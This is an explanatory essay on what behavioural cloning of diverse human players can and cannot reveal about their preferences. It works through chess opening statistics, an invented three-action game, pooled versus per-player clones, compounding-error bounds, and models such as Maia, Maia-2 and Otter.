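# Imitating a population's behaviour to learn its preferences: what behavioural cloning of diverse human players can and cannot recover

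## Behavioural cloning and three meanings of preference

Behavioural cloning trains a computer model to act as people acted in recordings of their behaviour. If the recordings show thousands of people playing a game, and the model learns to play much as they do, it has learned what they want in one limited sense: it can predict what they will choose. But people also lose pieces they meant to keep, and two people can make the same move for different reasons. A model can predict this behaviour well without separately representing what the players wanted.

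Developers already apply behavioural cloning to very diverse groups of players. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) gathered 71,000 hours of public gameplay video from 818 creators and trained a single model on about 40,000 of those hours, covering more than 1,000 games. They chose videos with an on-screen gamepad that lights up as the player presses buttons, so that software could read each action. They also deliberately mixed casual and competitive play, so the model learned from people who differ in skill and probably in purpose.

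### From recorded moves to a policy

A chess position can introduce the basic terms. White opens by pushing the pawn in front of the king two squares, Black does the same, and White brings the queen out to the edge of the board (1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 in chess notation). The queen now attacks Black's undefended pawn on e5, and Black must choose a reply.

The chess site Lichess keeps a count. In Lichess' *King's Pawn Game*, a page of statistics on this opening, Black's replies divide as follows:

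| Black's reply | Share of games | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knight to c6 | 49% | Defends the pawn |
| Knight to f6 | 16% | Attacks the queen, leaves the pawn undefended |
| Pawn to d6 | 12% | Defends the pawn |
| Queen to f6 | 11% | Defends the pawn |
| Pawn to g6 | 4% | Attacks the queen, loses a rook |

Several rarer moves make up the rest. One of them, pushing the pawn to g6, is a blunder because White's queen can take the pawn on e5 and attack the king and a rook at once (Chessiverse, *Wayward Queen Attack*, 2026). Black has to save the king and loses the rook. White won 79% of the Lichess games in which Black played this move.

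A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The column of percentages is a policy for one situation: knight to c6 with probability 0.49, pawn to g6 with probability 0.04, and so on. A complete policy for chess would need a column like this for every position that could arise. Counting can't supply columns for the enormous number of positions that no recorded player reached, so a trained model has to generalise from the positions players did reach.

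Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) write in *Pixels to Play* that behavioural cloning "reframes control as supervised learning", which means training on examples that come with a correct answer. Each example is a situation the player faced, and the correct answer is whatever the player did next. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the method as learning a map from states to actions and traces it to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and Sammut in 1992.

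During training the model assigns a probability to every available action, and the training program then computes a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the action the player took. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability:

penalty = −ln π(a | s)

where π is the policy, s the situation and a the recorded action. If the player pushed the pawn to g6 and the model had given that move a probability of 0.04, the penalty is about 3.2. Had the model given it 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The program adjusts the model, over millions of recorded actions, to bring the total down.

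The formula doesn't depend on whether the move was good or whether the player was glad of it a second later. In training, the pawn push that loses a rook is as correct an answer as the knight move that defends the pawn. Builders of chess clones want this. Maia-2, a model of human chess that *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines, is designed to match human play at a given level, including the mistakes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, which picks the move the human played 57.1% of the time.

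The percentages in the table also combine players of different skill levels. Chessiverse breaks the Lichess games down by rating, a number that rises as a player wins. At a rating of 400, near the bottom of the scale, 13.9% of players push the pawn to g6 and only 30.3% find the knight move to c6. At 2500, 84.5% play the knight move, and the pawn push is no longer among the three most common replies. A pooled clone is a policy cloned from everybody's data with no indication of who played. A per-player clone also receives, or infers, which player or type of player to imitate. The two can give very different answers in the same position, though both use the same method and penalty.

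### The choice, the reward and the considered preference

In ordinary speech, "she preferred the pawn move" can just mean that she played it. Preference in this sense is *the choice made*, and this is the only sense in which a clone learns preferences directly. Comparing the clone's predictions with players' actual moves shows how well it has learned them.

Even here the data need care, because a recording is not a complete list of choices. Magne and colleagues found that a model trained on their raw video predicted "do nothing" too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing a button or moving a stick at least half the time. This filter is sensible for training a model to play, but it will tend to remove choices to stand still, such as waiting to ambush an opponent or looking at the scenery.

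A stronger sense of preference is *the reward that would explain the choices*. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much it is worth to someone. A simple one for chess gives 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and a half for a draw. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, developers have to supply these numbers. Yue and colleagues note that this means extracting a score or a result from the game itself. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

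The inference needs an assumption about how the person gets from values to actions. This process, including its biases and blind spots, is called the planner. In the earlier example of the pawn push to g6, if Black's planner is flawless, Black must have wanted to lose a rook. If the planner includes a tendency to sometimes overlook a queen's path along a diagonal that a pawn has just opened, an ordinary wish to win explains the move. Anyone who has taught a beginner would readily choose the second explanation, but they would be relying on their knowledge of beginners, which the move alone doesn't provide.

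Other moves are harder to interpret. The knight move to f6 lets the queen take the e5 pawn, and Lichess lists it as the Kiddie Countergambit. A gambit is a deliberate sacrifice, usually of a pawn, to get one's pieces out faster. Some people who play the move know they are giving up the pawn, while others have presumably noticed only that the knight attacks the queen. Chessiverse finds the move in 24.6% of games at a rating of 400 and still in 6.4% at 2500. It is hard to believe that many players at 2500 have missed an undefended pawn on the second move. At 400, the same recorded move could be a sacrifice or an oversight, and a clone that reproduces its frequency exactly does not help us tell which.

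A system can also contain a reward function unrelated to the players' values. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a behavioural clone on 9,875 hours of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. At the start of a match, each player crosses a small island to one of three launch pads. The pads throw players onto different parts of the main map, so the best one may depend on where the opposing team is. The clone reached a pad in 56% of its attempts and favoured the middle one, as the human players had.

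Jelley and colleagues then wanted an agent that always went to one particular pad. They trained a second model to score attempts, using comparisons generated by a fixed rule. The rule ranked reaching the chosen pad above reaching another, reaching any pad above reaching none, and faster attempts above slower ones with the same result. The scores reflected a game designer's wish, as intended. However accurately the model predicted them, they would not have been an estimate of what the people in those 9,875 hours had valued.

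The third sense is the *considered preference*, which is what a person would want when informed, after reflection and free of errors they would disown. Theories differ over how much information and reflection to require, but in easy cases the details hardly matter. A beginner who is shown the queen's reply to the pawn push will want to take the move back. In *Is Scholars Mate The Best Beginner Opening?*, CoachJKane writes that more than 63 million beginners on Chess.com have lost a rook this way. That is probably the number of games rather than people, since the figure comes from a tool that counts games and one person can fall for the trick repeatedly. Either way, a choice can be very common even though hardly anyone who made it would stand by it.

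That case is easy because the beginner's goal stays fixed. The beginner wants to win both before and after seeing the queen's reply, and only their opinion of the pawn move changes. A harder case is someone who stays up until two every night playing one more game and, when they think it over at breakfast, would rather have slept. No fact about chess shows that this person made a mistake. Whether their preference at breakfast should outrank their preference at midnight is a question about the person, which even a perfect explanation of every move in every game would not answer.

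### Why games suit the question

Some games have a goal that everyone agrees to in advance. *Article 1* of the international chess federation (FIDE) rules states that each player's objective is to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. Researchers can therefore check a clone against a standard that doesn't come from the players' behaviour. They can test whether a cloned policy wins more often than the people it copied, or whether a popular move is a bad one, without interviewing the players.

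In a rated game of chess, it is a fair first guess that both sides would rather win than lose, but this agreed goal is not all that chess players want. Yue and colleagues point out that people play for recreation, and they hope a game-playing model will one day follow instructions such as "win using only an ax". Someone who enjoys that sort of handicap wants more than to win.

Open-ended online worlds don't support such a guess. *EVE Online* is a space game more than twenty years old in which players can mine together or fight one another. Dutchcowboys' *Deze 23 jaar oude game gaat Google gebruiken voor AI-training* quotes a statement in which the game's studio calls it a universe with its own economy, politics, feuds, scams and friendships. Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* also stresses how much choice players have in how they move through the game world.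 A pilot who spends a year building up a mining business and one who spends it swindling miners may both be playing well by their own standards. The rules don't state what either is trying to do, so there is no agreed standard for judging a clone of the two together.

Google DeepMind took a minority stake in the studio in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*, the company uses an offline copy of the game, not the live server, to study how models handle long-term planning, memory and continual learning. This is a different project from cloning the players. But the variety that makes such a world attractive for testing models would also make it hard to infer from players' logs what they want.

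### An invented game with three actions

Nobody knows real players' true preferences beyond the agreed goal, so a clone can't be checked against them. An invented example can specify those preferences from the start. The three-action game below is invented, and its numbers do not describe any real game or population.

In every round, each of 100 players either trades, hunts or gambles. On reflection, 55 of them want only to trade and the other 45 want only to hunt, so nobody wants to gamble. The activity a player wants is worth 1 to that player, and the other two are worth 0.

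However, each player does the wanted activity in only half of all rounds, gambles in 40%, and does the other activity in the remaining 10%.

| | Trade | Hunt | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 players who want to trade: share of rounds | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Worth to each of them | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 players who want to hunt: share of rounds | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Worth to each of them | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rows of percentages are policies, and the rows of ones and zeros are reward functions. The planner is whatever leads a person who values only trading to gamble in two rounds out of five. It could be habit, a flashing button or a bad estimate of the odds; the example doesn't specify. A behavioural cloner has data only on actions, not on what each activity is worth. It doesn't have the two group labels either, unless somebody records them.

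Three things make it hard to infer what players want from such data. The first is that *players differ*. A trader and a hunter can want opposite things in the same situation, so a record that pools their behaviour mixes two aims and may not describe any single person.

Another is that *players err*. How much this matters depends on whether their errors are independent or shared. Independent errors vary from player to player, as when one beginner blunders with a pawn and the next with a bishop, and they tend to cancel out across many players. A shared bias leads most players away from what they want in the same direction. Gambling in the three-action game is a shared bias because traders and hunters, who disagree about what is worth doing, mistakenly gamble equally often.

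The remaining obstacle is that *reflection may change what players want*. The invented game avoids this problem because its description states what everyone wants on reflection. A real player in the middle of a gambling streak might sincerely say that gambling is the best part of the game, and a month later wish the option had never been there. Unlike a mistake, which is an action that fails to serve a goal the player already has, reflection may change the goal itself. If the player reflects only after the recording, or never does, the outcome of that reflection isn't in the data.

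## What a clone trained on everyone reproduces

Suppose a developer records the 100 players of the three-action game for 1,000 rounds each and trains a pooled clone on all the data. The game has only one situation, so the 100,000 recorded pairs of situation and action differ only in the action. The expected counts are 32,000 trades, 28,000 hunts and 40,000 gambles.

The training program averages the penalty −ln π(a | s) over all the pairs. This average is the cross-entropy loss, and here it comes to

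loss = −[0.32 ln π(trade) + 0.28 ln π(hunt) + 0.40 ln π(gamble)]

The three probabilities have to add up to 1, so the program can raise one only by lowering another. Moving a little probability from gambling to trading lowers the loss at a rate of 0.32/π(trade) and raises it at a rate of 0.40/π(gamble). The move lowers the loss overall until the two ratios are equal, and the same is true for any other two actions. The ratios are all equal only when each probability matches that action's share of the data.

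| Policy | Trade | Hunt | Gamble | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the players' shares | 32% | 28% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Guesses evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| Trades and hunts 55 to 45, almost never gambles | 54.5% | 44.5% | 1% | 2.26 |

The policy in the bottom row is close to what the 100 players want on reflection, yet its loss is about twice that of blind guessing. If it never gambled, its loss would be infinite, because it would give probability zero to a choice the players made 40,000 times.

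### Who counts for how much

In a game with many situations, a flexible enough model trained on enough data ends up with the players' shares of actions in each situation separately. Splitting those shares by player gives the mixture formula:

π_pool(a | s) = Σᵢ P(i | s) · πᵢ(a | s)

Here πᵢ is player i's own policy, and P(i | s) is the probability that a recorded visit to situation s, picked at random, came from player i. If player i contributed nᵢ rounds and spent a fraction dᵢ(s) of them in situation s, then

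P(i | s) = nᵢ dᵢ(s) / Σⱼ nⱼ dⱼ(s)

People who play more therefore have more influence on the clone. In the three-action game, suppose the 45 hunters play twice as many rounds as the 55 traders. Hunters are still a minority of the people, but they now supply 90 of every 145 rounds, or 62%. The clone's shares become 25.2% trading, 34.8% hunting and 40% gambling. It used to trade more than it hunted and now hunts more than it trades, although nobody's wishes have changed. The same happens with any dataset that developers measure in hours, such as NitroGen's gameplay video, unless they rebalance it.

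The weights also change from one situation to the next. A chess player who never answers White's king's pawn with the matching pawn move never faces the early queen attack that can follow, so they have weight zero in that position however many games they have played. In a game with levels, only people who survive the early levels supply data on the last one, so a pooled clone may play the first level like the general public and the last level like the few who reached it.

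Even one person's data can mix different levels of skill. In *Behaviourally Cloning River Raid Agents*, Diels and Kazmi (2020) tried to clone Diels's play at the 1982 video game River Raid. Diels's average score more than doubled over the 254 recorded games. A clone trained without information about when each game was played has to blend Diels's play as a beginner with the later, more practised play.

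### The average-reward result

The mixture formula implies that the pooled clone earns the average of what the players earned, weighted by how much data each player supplied. This holds for every reward function, including ones the developer has never thought of.

Three conditions have to hold. The clone must match the recorded shares exactly. Games must begin as they did in the recordings, and the game and other players must respond to each action as they did then. And the reward must be a sum of amounts that each depend only on one situation and the action taken in it.

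The proof goes through the game round by round, treating the round number as part of the situation. In round one, the clone faces the same mix of situations as the players did, because games start the same way. It picks actions in the players' proportions, so it also reaches each round-two situation as often as they did. The same argument applies to every later round. Each combination of situation and action is therefore exactly as common in the clone's play as in the pooled recordings, so any reward that is a sum over those combinations is also the same. The weights are each player's share of the rounds for reward per round, and each player's share of the games for reward per game.

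Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove the simplest version in *Transcendence*. They assume that every player faces the same distribution of situations and supplies the same amount of data, so the trained model is the average of the players' policies. Their Proposition 1 is that, on any reward function, at least one player then does as well as the model or better, because the model's expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards and can't exceed the highest of them.

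Zhang and colleagues add that the limit may fail if different players supply the data for different situations. If one person records only openings and another only endgames, and each plays the other's part badly, the clone would play whole games better than either. Its score would still equal the average of their scores in the recordings, but neither player could score that much across a whole game. Their main way past the limit is to sample at a low temperature, which changes the policy so that it no longer matches the players' average.

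In the three-action game, the result can be checked by hand. The traders earned 0.5 per round on their own reward function. The hunters earned 0.1 on it, since they traded in a tenth of their rounds. The weighted average is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.32, which is the clone's share of trading. The same calculation on the hunters' reward function gives the clone 0.28 per round, while each group would get 0.5 on its own reward function from its own play.

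So the guarantee is weaker than it sounds when people want different things, because the average includes the play of people with other goals. If traders were only 5% of the players and everybody played equally often, the clone would be worth 0.12 per round to a trader, barely more than the 0.1 a trader would get from a hunter's play. The result is more reassuring in rated chess, where nearly everyone shares a goal. A perfect pooled clone that faced the same opponents would score as well as the recorded players did on average.

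The condition that rewards add up also rules out some things players plainly care about, such as seeing a plan through. Consider a version of the invented game in which every trader trades in all ten rounds and every hunter hunts in all ten. A clone that considers only the current round trades with probability 0.55 and hunts with probability 0.45, independently each round. It gets the totals right, but the players stick to one activity in every game, and the clone does so in only about 0.3% of games (0.55¹⁰ + 0.45¹⁰), so it gives almost nothing to anyone who values seeing a plan through.

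A policy that always trades would copy whole games better, since it would reproduce 55% of them exactly, but training rejects it because its loss on the hunters' rounds is infinite. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this kind of failure in general. They prove that when a model can't represent the behaviour it copies, training on a loss summed over steps can leave its whole sequences much further from the originals than those of the best available model, and that the gap can grow with sequence length. One of their examples of such a mismatch is a model without memory copying behaviour that depends on the past. A clone that receives the earlier rounds can largely avoid the problem here, because one round shows whether it is copying a trader or a hunter.

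### What happens when the fit is imperfect

Cross-entropy preserves distinct alternatives, but some other training penalties average them. Suppose a boat has to pass an island, and half the players steer 30 degrees left while the other half steer 30 degrees right. A developer might have the model output a single angle and penalise it by the square of its difference from the player's angle. An output of 30 degrees right matches half the players and is off by 60 degrees for the other half, for an average penalty of 1,800. An output of zero is off by 30 degrees for every player, for an average of 900. Zero has the lowest average penalty of any angle, but it steers the boat into the island, which no player did.

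The usual remedy is to divide the angles into bands and have the model give each band a probability. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach. It also surveys earlier work on a separate problem: when actions are continuous, even a single player who always does the same thing in the same situation can be hard to imitate.

Small errors can also build up. A clone that makes one odd move may land in a situation the players never reached, where it has no examples to copy and another odd move is likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the resulting loss, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the bound. If a game has H rounds worth up to 1 point each, and the clone errs with probability ε per round in the situations the player visits, the chance of at least one error is at most Hε. One error can lose at most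 all the remaining points, which total no more than H, so the clone's expected shortfall over the game is at most about H²ε.

With one error per thousand rounds, that allows a loss of 10 points in a 100-round game and 90 in a 300-round game. In a 1,000-round game, the clone could lose everything. Ross and Bagnell also found a three-situation game in which losses do grow with the square of the game's length.

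Foster and colleagues showed that a clone trained with the logarithmic penalty can need fewer recorded games than the older analysis suggested. The logarithms of the move probabilities in a game add up to the logarithm of the whole game's probability, so this training fits whole games and not only isolated moves. If the player always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model can represent that behaviour and uses the same parameters in every round, the number of recorded games needed to keep the total shortfall fixed grows in proportion to H rather than H². In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not increase the clone's shortfall once they had put rewards on a common scale.

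But the pooled record of many players looks like the work of one player who acts at random, even if each player is perfectly consistent. Foster and colleagues prove that, for players who randomise, the quadratic growth can't be avoided in general when every round is worth points, so a game ten times as long may need a hundred times as many recordings. If the reward is a single result at the end, as in chess, the number of recordings needed again doesn't depend on the game's length.

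All these bounds compare the clone with the players as they played, slips included. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what it takes to match a player without the slips. In their model, each recorded action comes from a clean policy with probability 1 − η and from noise with probability η. In the hardest cases, the number of recordings needed grows like 1/(1 − η)^H, where H is the number of rounds, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. If a tenth of actions are noise, going from 50 rounds to 100 multiplies the requirement by about 194. In easier cases, choosing the most common action can sometimes remove errors with far fewer recordings. Sriraman and colleagues also show that the exponential growth disappears if the learner can ask the noisy player what to do in the situations the learner reaches, which isn't possible for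 a developer who has only old recordings.

Errors can grow even faster in continuous control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a proof that, in some settings, a clone's small error on the demonstrator's own path can grow like 2^H as the clone acts. This is a greater concern for cloning play with an analogue stick than for cloning chess.

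Diels and Kazmi's attempt to clone a human River Raid player went badly. They first cloned a computer player that had stopped learning. With 2,000 training games, the overall frequencies of the clone's actions came very close to the original's, at a distance of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. For the human player, they had about two and a half hours of play, and the distance was 0.52. The clone's scores and survival times did not resemble the human's either. They blame the shortage of data, the clone's drift into unfamiliar situations, and the player's improvement and inconsistency, but their experiment can't separate these causes. More data might not have been enough, and starting from the clone of the computer player made the results worse.

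A developer can miss such failures by checking only how well a clone predicts recorded actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other physical systems, warns that low prediction error on recordings does not guarantee success at the task. The clone's own actions can lead it into situations that the recorded people never encountered.

### A learner that can copy only the failures

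So far the clone has been able, in principle, to do what the players did. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a robot that can't fully match the person teaching it to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

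By many natural measures of similarity, Christiano argues, the best imitation available to this robot is to fail every time. Cross-entropy gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that, with luck, the robot can manage a three-second stack once in a thousand attempts. Its loss is then

loss = −[0.95 ln π(fast stack) + 0.05 ln π(collapse)]

The slow stack doesn't appear in the loss formula because the person never did it. Any probability the robot gives to stacking slowly leaves less for the outcomes that do appear. The robot therefore gets the lowest loss by attempting the fast stack, which succeeds 0.1% of the time and ends with the pile collapsing the other 99.9%. Someone who wanted the blocks stacked would much prefer the slow stack.

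The average-reward result does not apply here, because its first condition has failed. The person succeeded 95% of the time, and the closest copy almost never does. A game clone that reacts more slowly than people could have the same problem. It might be unable to complete a fast sequence of moves that most players complete, but still able to reproduce the failed attempts.

Christiano uses the example to challenge the safety hope that a system trained to copy its user will never do anything the user wouldn't do. The robot that always drops the blocks only does things the user has done, but its habits are nothing like the user's, and the recordings don't include the behaviour the user would actually want. He thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well the robot carries out the intended behaviour. That again requires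 knowing what people value, which copying was supposed to avoid.

### Clones as stand-ins for people

Some purposes require only predicting what people will do. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used cloned players to design a rule for sharing a common resource, with the aim of maximising total earnings. An earlier study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had used clones in a similar way to train a system that aimed to win players' votes.

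In the game, four people share a pool of 200 flowers. Each round, a manager hands out flowers from the pool. Each player keeps some as money and returns the rest. The number of returned flowers grows by 40% before they go back into the pool, which can never hold more than 200. If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, the pool lasts indefinitely. Any one player can earn more by keeping a larger share, but if they all do, the pool shrinks and the game can end early.

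Koster and colleagues began by training neural networks on 537 recorded games to predict how much a player would return, given the current offers, what everyone returned in the previous round, the size of the pool and a memory of the game so far. The networks divided the possible amounts into bands and learned by cross-entropy, which avoided the problem of the boat and the island. During play, however, each clone took its most probable band and drew an amount at random from within it, so it gave a typical response rather than the full mixture. The researchers also chose which four trained versions to keep partly by how much they earned, favouring clones that earned a lot under hand-designed managers and little under a manager that shared out flowers at random.

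They then trained an artificial manager by reinforcement learning, with the clones as its only players and the group's total earnings as its reward. They tested it on new people alongside three hand-designed managers, with 40 groups of four under each manager. One hand-designed manager gave everyone equal shares, another gave flowers in proportion to what each player had last returned, and the third mixed the two rules.

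Groups under the trained manager earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best hand-designed rule. Their earnings were also less unequal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds with at least one player still receiving flowers, but none lasted with all four still receiving them. Under the trained manager, 65% of games lasted, and in more than half of those all four players were still taking part. The earlier games simulated with clones closely overlapped with the human games in earnings, inequality and how long the pool survived.

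That is more than the average-reward result guarantees, since a new manager changes the surroundings. It probably helped that the researchers had varied the sharing rule at random between training games, which gave the clones examples of how people respond to both generous and strict managers. In a later, harder test, Koster and colleagues designed a simpler manager that shares almost in proportion to past returns until the pool is nearly full, and then moves towards equal shares. They used the clones to tune it, and simulations with the clones predicted that it would do about as well as the trained manager. It did so with new human groups, although the clones had no training data from that rule.

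Other forecasts remain untested. For example, games under the trained manager lasted 271 rounds on average in longer simulations, but the human games in that experiment stopped at 40.

The clones could help with this design because the researchers had already decided what to maximise. After retraining the clones on 990 games, Koster and colleagues used them to train a second artificial manager, then tested it and the simple rule on 80 human groups each. The new manager produced higher total earnings, but players preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The instructions may partly explain this preference, since they described how the simple rule worked but gave only the artificial manager's goal. The researchers learned of the preference from a questionnaire. The clones could predict how many flowers a player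 would return, but they had no output for which manager the player preferred.

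## Telling different players apart

Suppose everyone in a game starts in a village. The 55 traders walk past a warehouse, cross a bridge and go on to the market. The 45 hunters walk past the kennels, cross the same bridge and go on to the forest. No player ever varies their route. A developer trains a pooled clone on their journeys and gives it only its current location as input.

The clone sets off past the warehouse in 55% of its games, as the players did. At the bridge it has no record of the path it took, so it heads for the market 55% of the time, whichever way it came. It visits every place as often as the players did, but in 49.5% of its games (2 × 0.55 × 0.45) it follows one group's route to the bridge and the other group's route after it, which no player in the recordings did.

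The clone's visits match the players' for the same reason that explains the average-reward result, and *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) cites a theorem for this. No such guarantee covers what follows a particular move, as *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) points out. Players who passed the warehouse always reached the market, but the clone reaches it from there only 55% of the time. A developer who compared only where the clone and the players had been would miss this difference. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) also distinguishes the future under an average policy from the average of the futures under each policy.

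### Working out who is playing

On this map, a clone that remembers the warehouse knows it is copying a trader. The three-action game is less tidy, because traders sometimes hunt and hunters sometimes trade, so earlier rounds only shift the probabilities. Before the first round, the chance that a randomly chosen player is a trader is 55%. If the player then trades, Bayes' rule gives

P(trader | trade) = (0.55 × 0.5) / (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

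The model's "belief" about the player is just this probability. It also changes the forecast for the next round:

| Rounds so far | Chance of a trader | Next: trade | Next: hunt | Next: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| One trade | 86% | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Two trades | 97% | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| One trade, one hunt | 55% | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| One gamble | 55% | 32% | 28% | 40% |

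Each trade multiplies the odds that a player is a trader by five, and each hunt divides them by five. A gamble leaves the odds unchanged because both groups gamble equally often.

The developer doesn't have to program this calculation. If the developer gives the clone the earlier rounds as input and trains it with the usual penalty, the forecasts in the table minimise that penalty. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) notes that predicting from the whole history amounts to Bayesian prediction when a hidden factor, here the player's type, governs the sequence.

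With a long enough history, the average loss per round falls from 1.09 towards 0.94, and the share of rounds in which the clone's most probable action matches the player's rises from 40% to nearly 50%. That share can't go higher, because a trader trades in a random half of all rounds and is unpredictable in the other half. Chess must have a similar ceiling, though nobody knows its level, so when a model matches 57% of human moves, its misses aren't necessarily due to flaws in the model.

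The gambling forecast stays at 40% throughout. Memory helps the clone tell traders from hunters, but it does nothing about a bias they share.

### When the clone's own moves count as evidence

So far, the history has come from a human player. When the clone plays by itself, the history consists of its own actions. This can be harmless if the aim is to generate games like those of a randomly chosen player. A clone that happens to trade first is then more likely to trade again, so it will act as a fairly consistent trader, and it will do so in about the right share of games.

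Errors arise when the recorded players had information that the clone lacks. Suppose the clone replaces a particular person who lost their connection before the first round. If it happens to trade, its estimate that the missing person is a trader rises from 55% to 86%. The estimate should stay at 55%, because the clone's own random choice is no evidence about that person.

Ortega and colleagues call this fault self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the recordings, an expert who knows which box holds the prize opens it every time. A clone without that information picks a box at random. But because the box the expert opened always held the prize, the clone predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, whichever box it picked.

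Seeing the outcome doesn't always cure the fault. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the clone tries machine 3 and wins nothing. It can update in two ways:

counting its own move as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

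counting only the outcome: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Here θ is the best machine, a is the machine played, o is the outcome, and do(a) marks an action that the clone chose itself. The probability that machine 3 is the best is 20% before the attempt. Under the faulty rule, it rises to 33% after the loss, since an expert would probably have chosen machine 3 only if it were the best. Under the correct rule, it falls to 8%.

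Ortega and colleagues ran each rule three times for twenty rounds. The clone settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with the faulty rule, but ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three runs with the correct one. The demonstration is small, but the arithmetic explains the result well enough.

In general, training on recordings alone can't remove the fault. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the clone act during training while an expert, who knows the hidden fact, states what they would have done at each step. With only recordings, the clone may choose box 2 where the expert chose box 1, and the rest of the recording is then useless. The developer can't switch to another recording that starts with box 2, because the prize may have been elsewhere in that game. More recordings don't solve this problem, so a developer who has only recordings needs to make some assumption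 about the hidden fact.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study cases in which the history eventually reveals what the expert knew. They prove that learners who practise in the game during training are better able to recover from early mistakes, even without an expert to question. Learners who train only on recordings often "latch", repeating their past actions. The fault also matters less when the screen shows most of what the player knew, and Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible in many such domains.

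Developers of game clones have met a similar problem, in which a model can use past actions as a shortcut. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a driving model that receives images of the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a hazard, the brake indicator turns on, so the model may learn to brake whenever the indicator is on.

Yue and colleagues' game-playing model relied on the previous key press as a shortcut for predicting the next one, since players often hold a key down for many frames. It did well on recorded data but played poorly until they hid its past actions from it. However, without its earlier actions, the model can't learn some patterns that depend on them. In the racing game Need for Speed, for example, a player may shift into gear at any point during the countdown, and the model can't learn that the shift becomes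 more likely as the countdown goes on. Hiding actions also removes some of the evidence about who is playing.

### Labels for skill

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by giving the clone information about the player. Chess sites make this easy because they record a rating for everyone.

McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) introduced the chess model Maia in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained nine versions, each on Lichess games from a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each version takes the position and some recent history and gives a probability for each move. They tested each one on 10,000 games from every band, leaving out the first five moves by each side and moves made with under 30 seconds left. Each version was most accurate near the band it had trained on.

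Weakening an ordinary chess program did not have this effect. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead the program Stockfish could search, its stronger versions were generally better at predicting human moves, even those of fairly weak players. Weak players evidently differ from strong ones in more than how far ahead they look.

However, separate models can make inconsistent predictions. In a given position, the model for one rating band may predict the right move, the model for the next band up may predict a blunder, and the one above that may predict the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes the position and both players' rating bands as input. The bands affect how it processes the board, so a user can hold the position fixed and change only the rating, as *Playing Dumb* does with 11 rating categories. In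 the paper's tests, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for the original Maia.

*Otter* (2026) presents a newer model that also takes in the history of the game and the time on the clock. The table shows how often each model's most probable move was the one the human played:

| Players | Maia for 1100 | Maia for 1500 | Maia for 1900 | Maia-2 | Otter |
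|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (up to 1600) | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% | 54.7% |
| Advanced | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Master | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% | 57.1% |

The figures for Maia and Maia-2 come from the same test, run by Tang and colleagues. Otter's developers reported their own figures for it and compared them with published results for Maia-2, so differences in the test data may account for part of the gap.

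Rating labels matter more than one would infer from Maia-2's small improvements over Maia. The Maia model trained on 1100-rated players is more than seven points less accurate at predicting masters' moves than the one trained on 1900-rated players, but three points more accurate for the weakest group. Maia-2 uses a single set of weights and is slightly more accurate in every group than the best of the three Maia models for that group.

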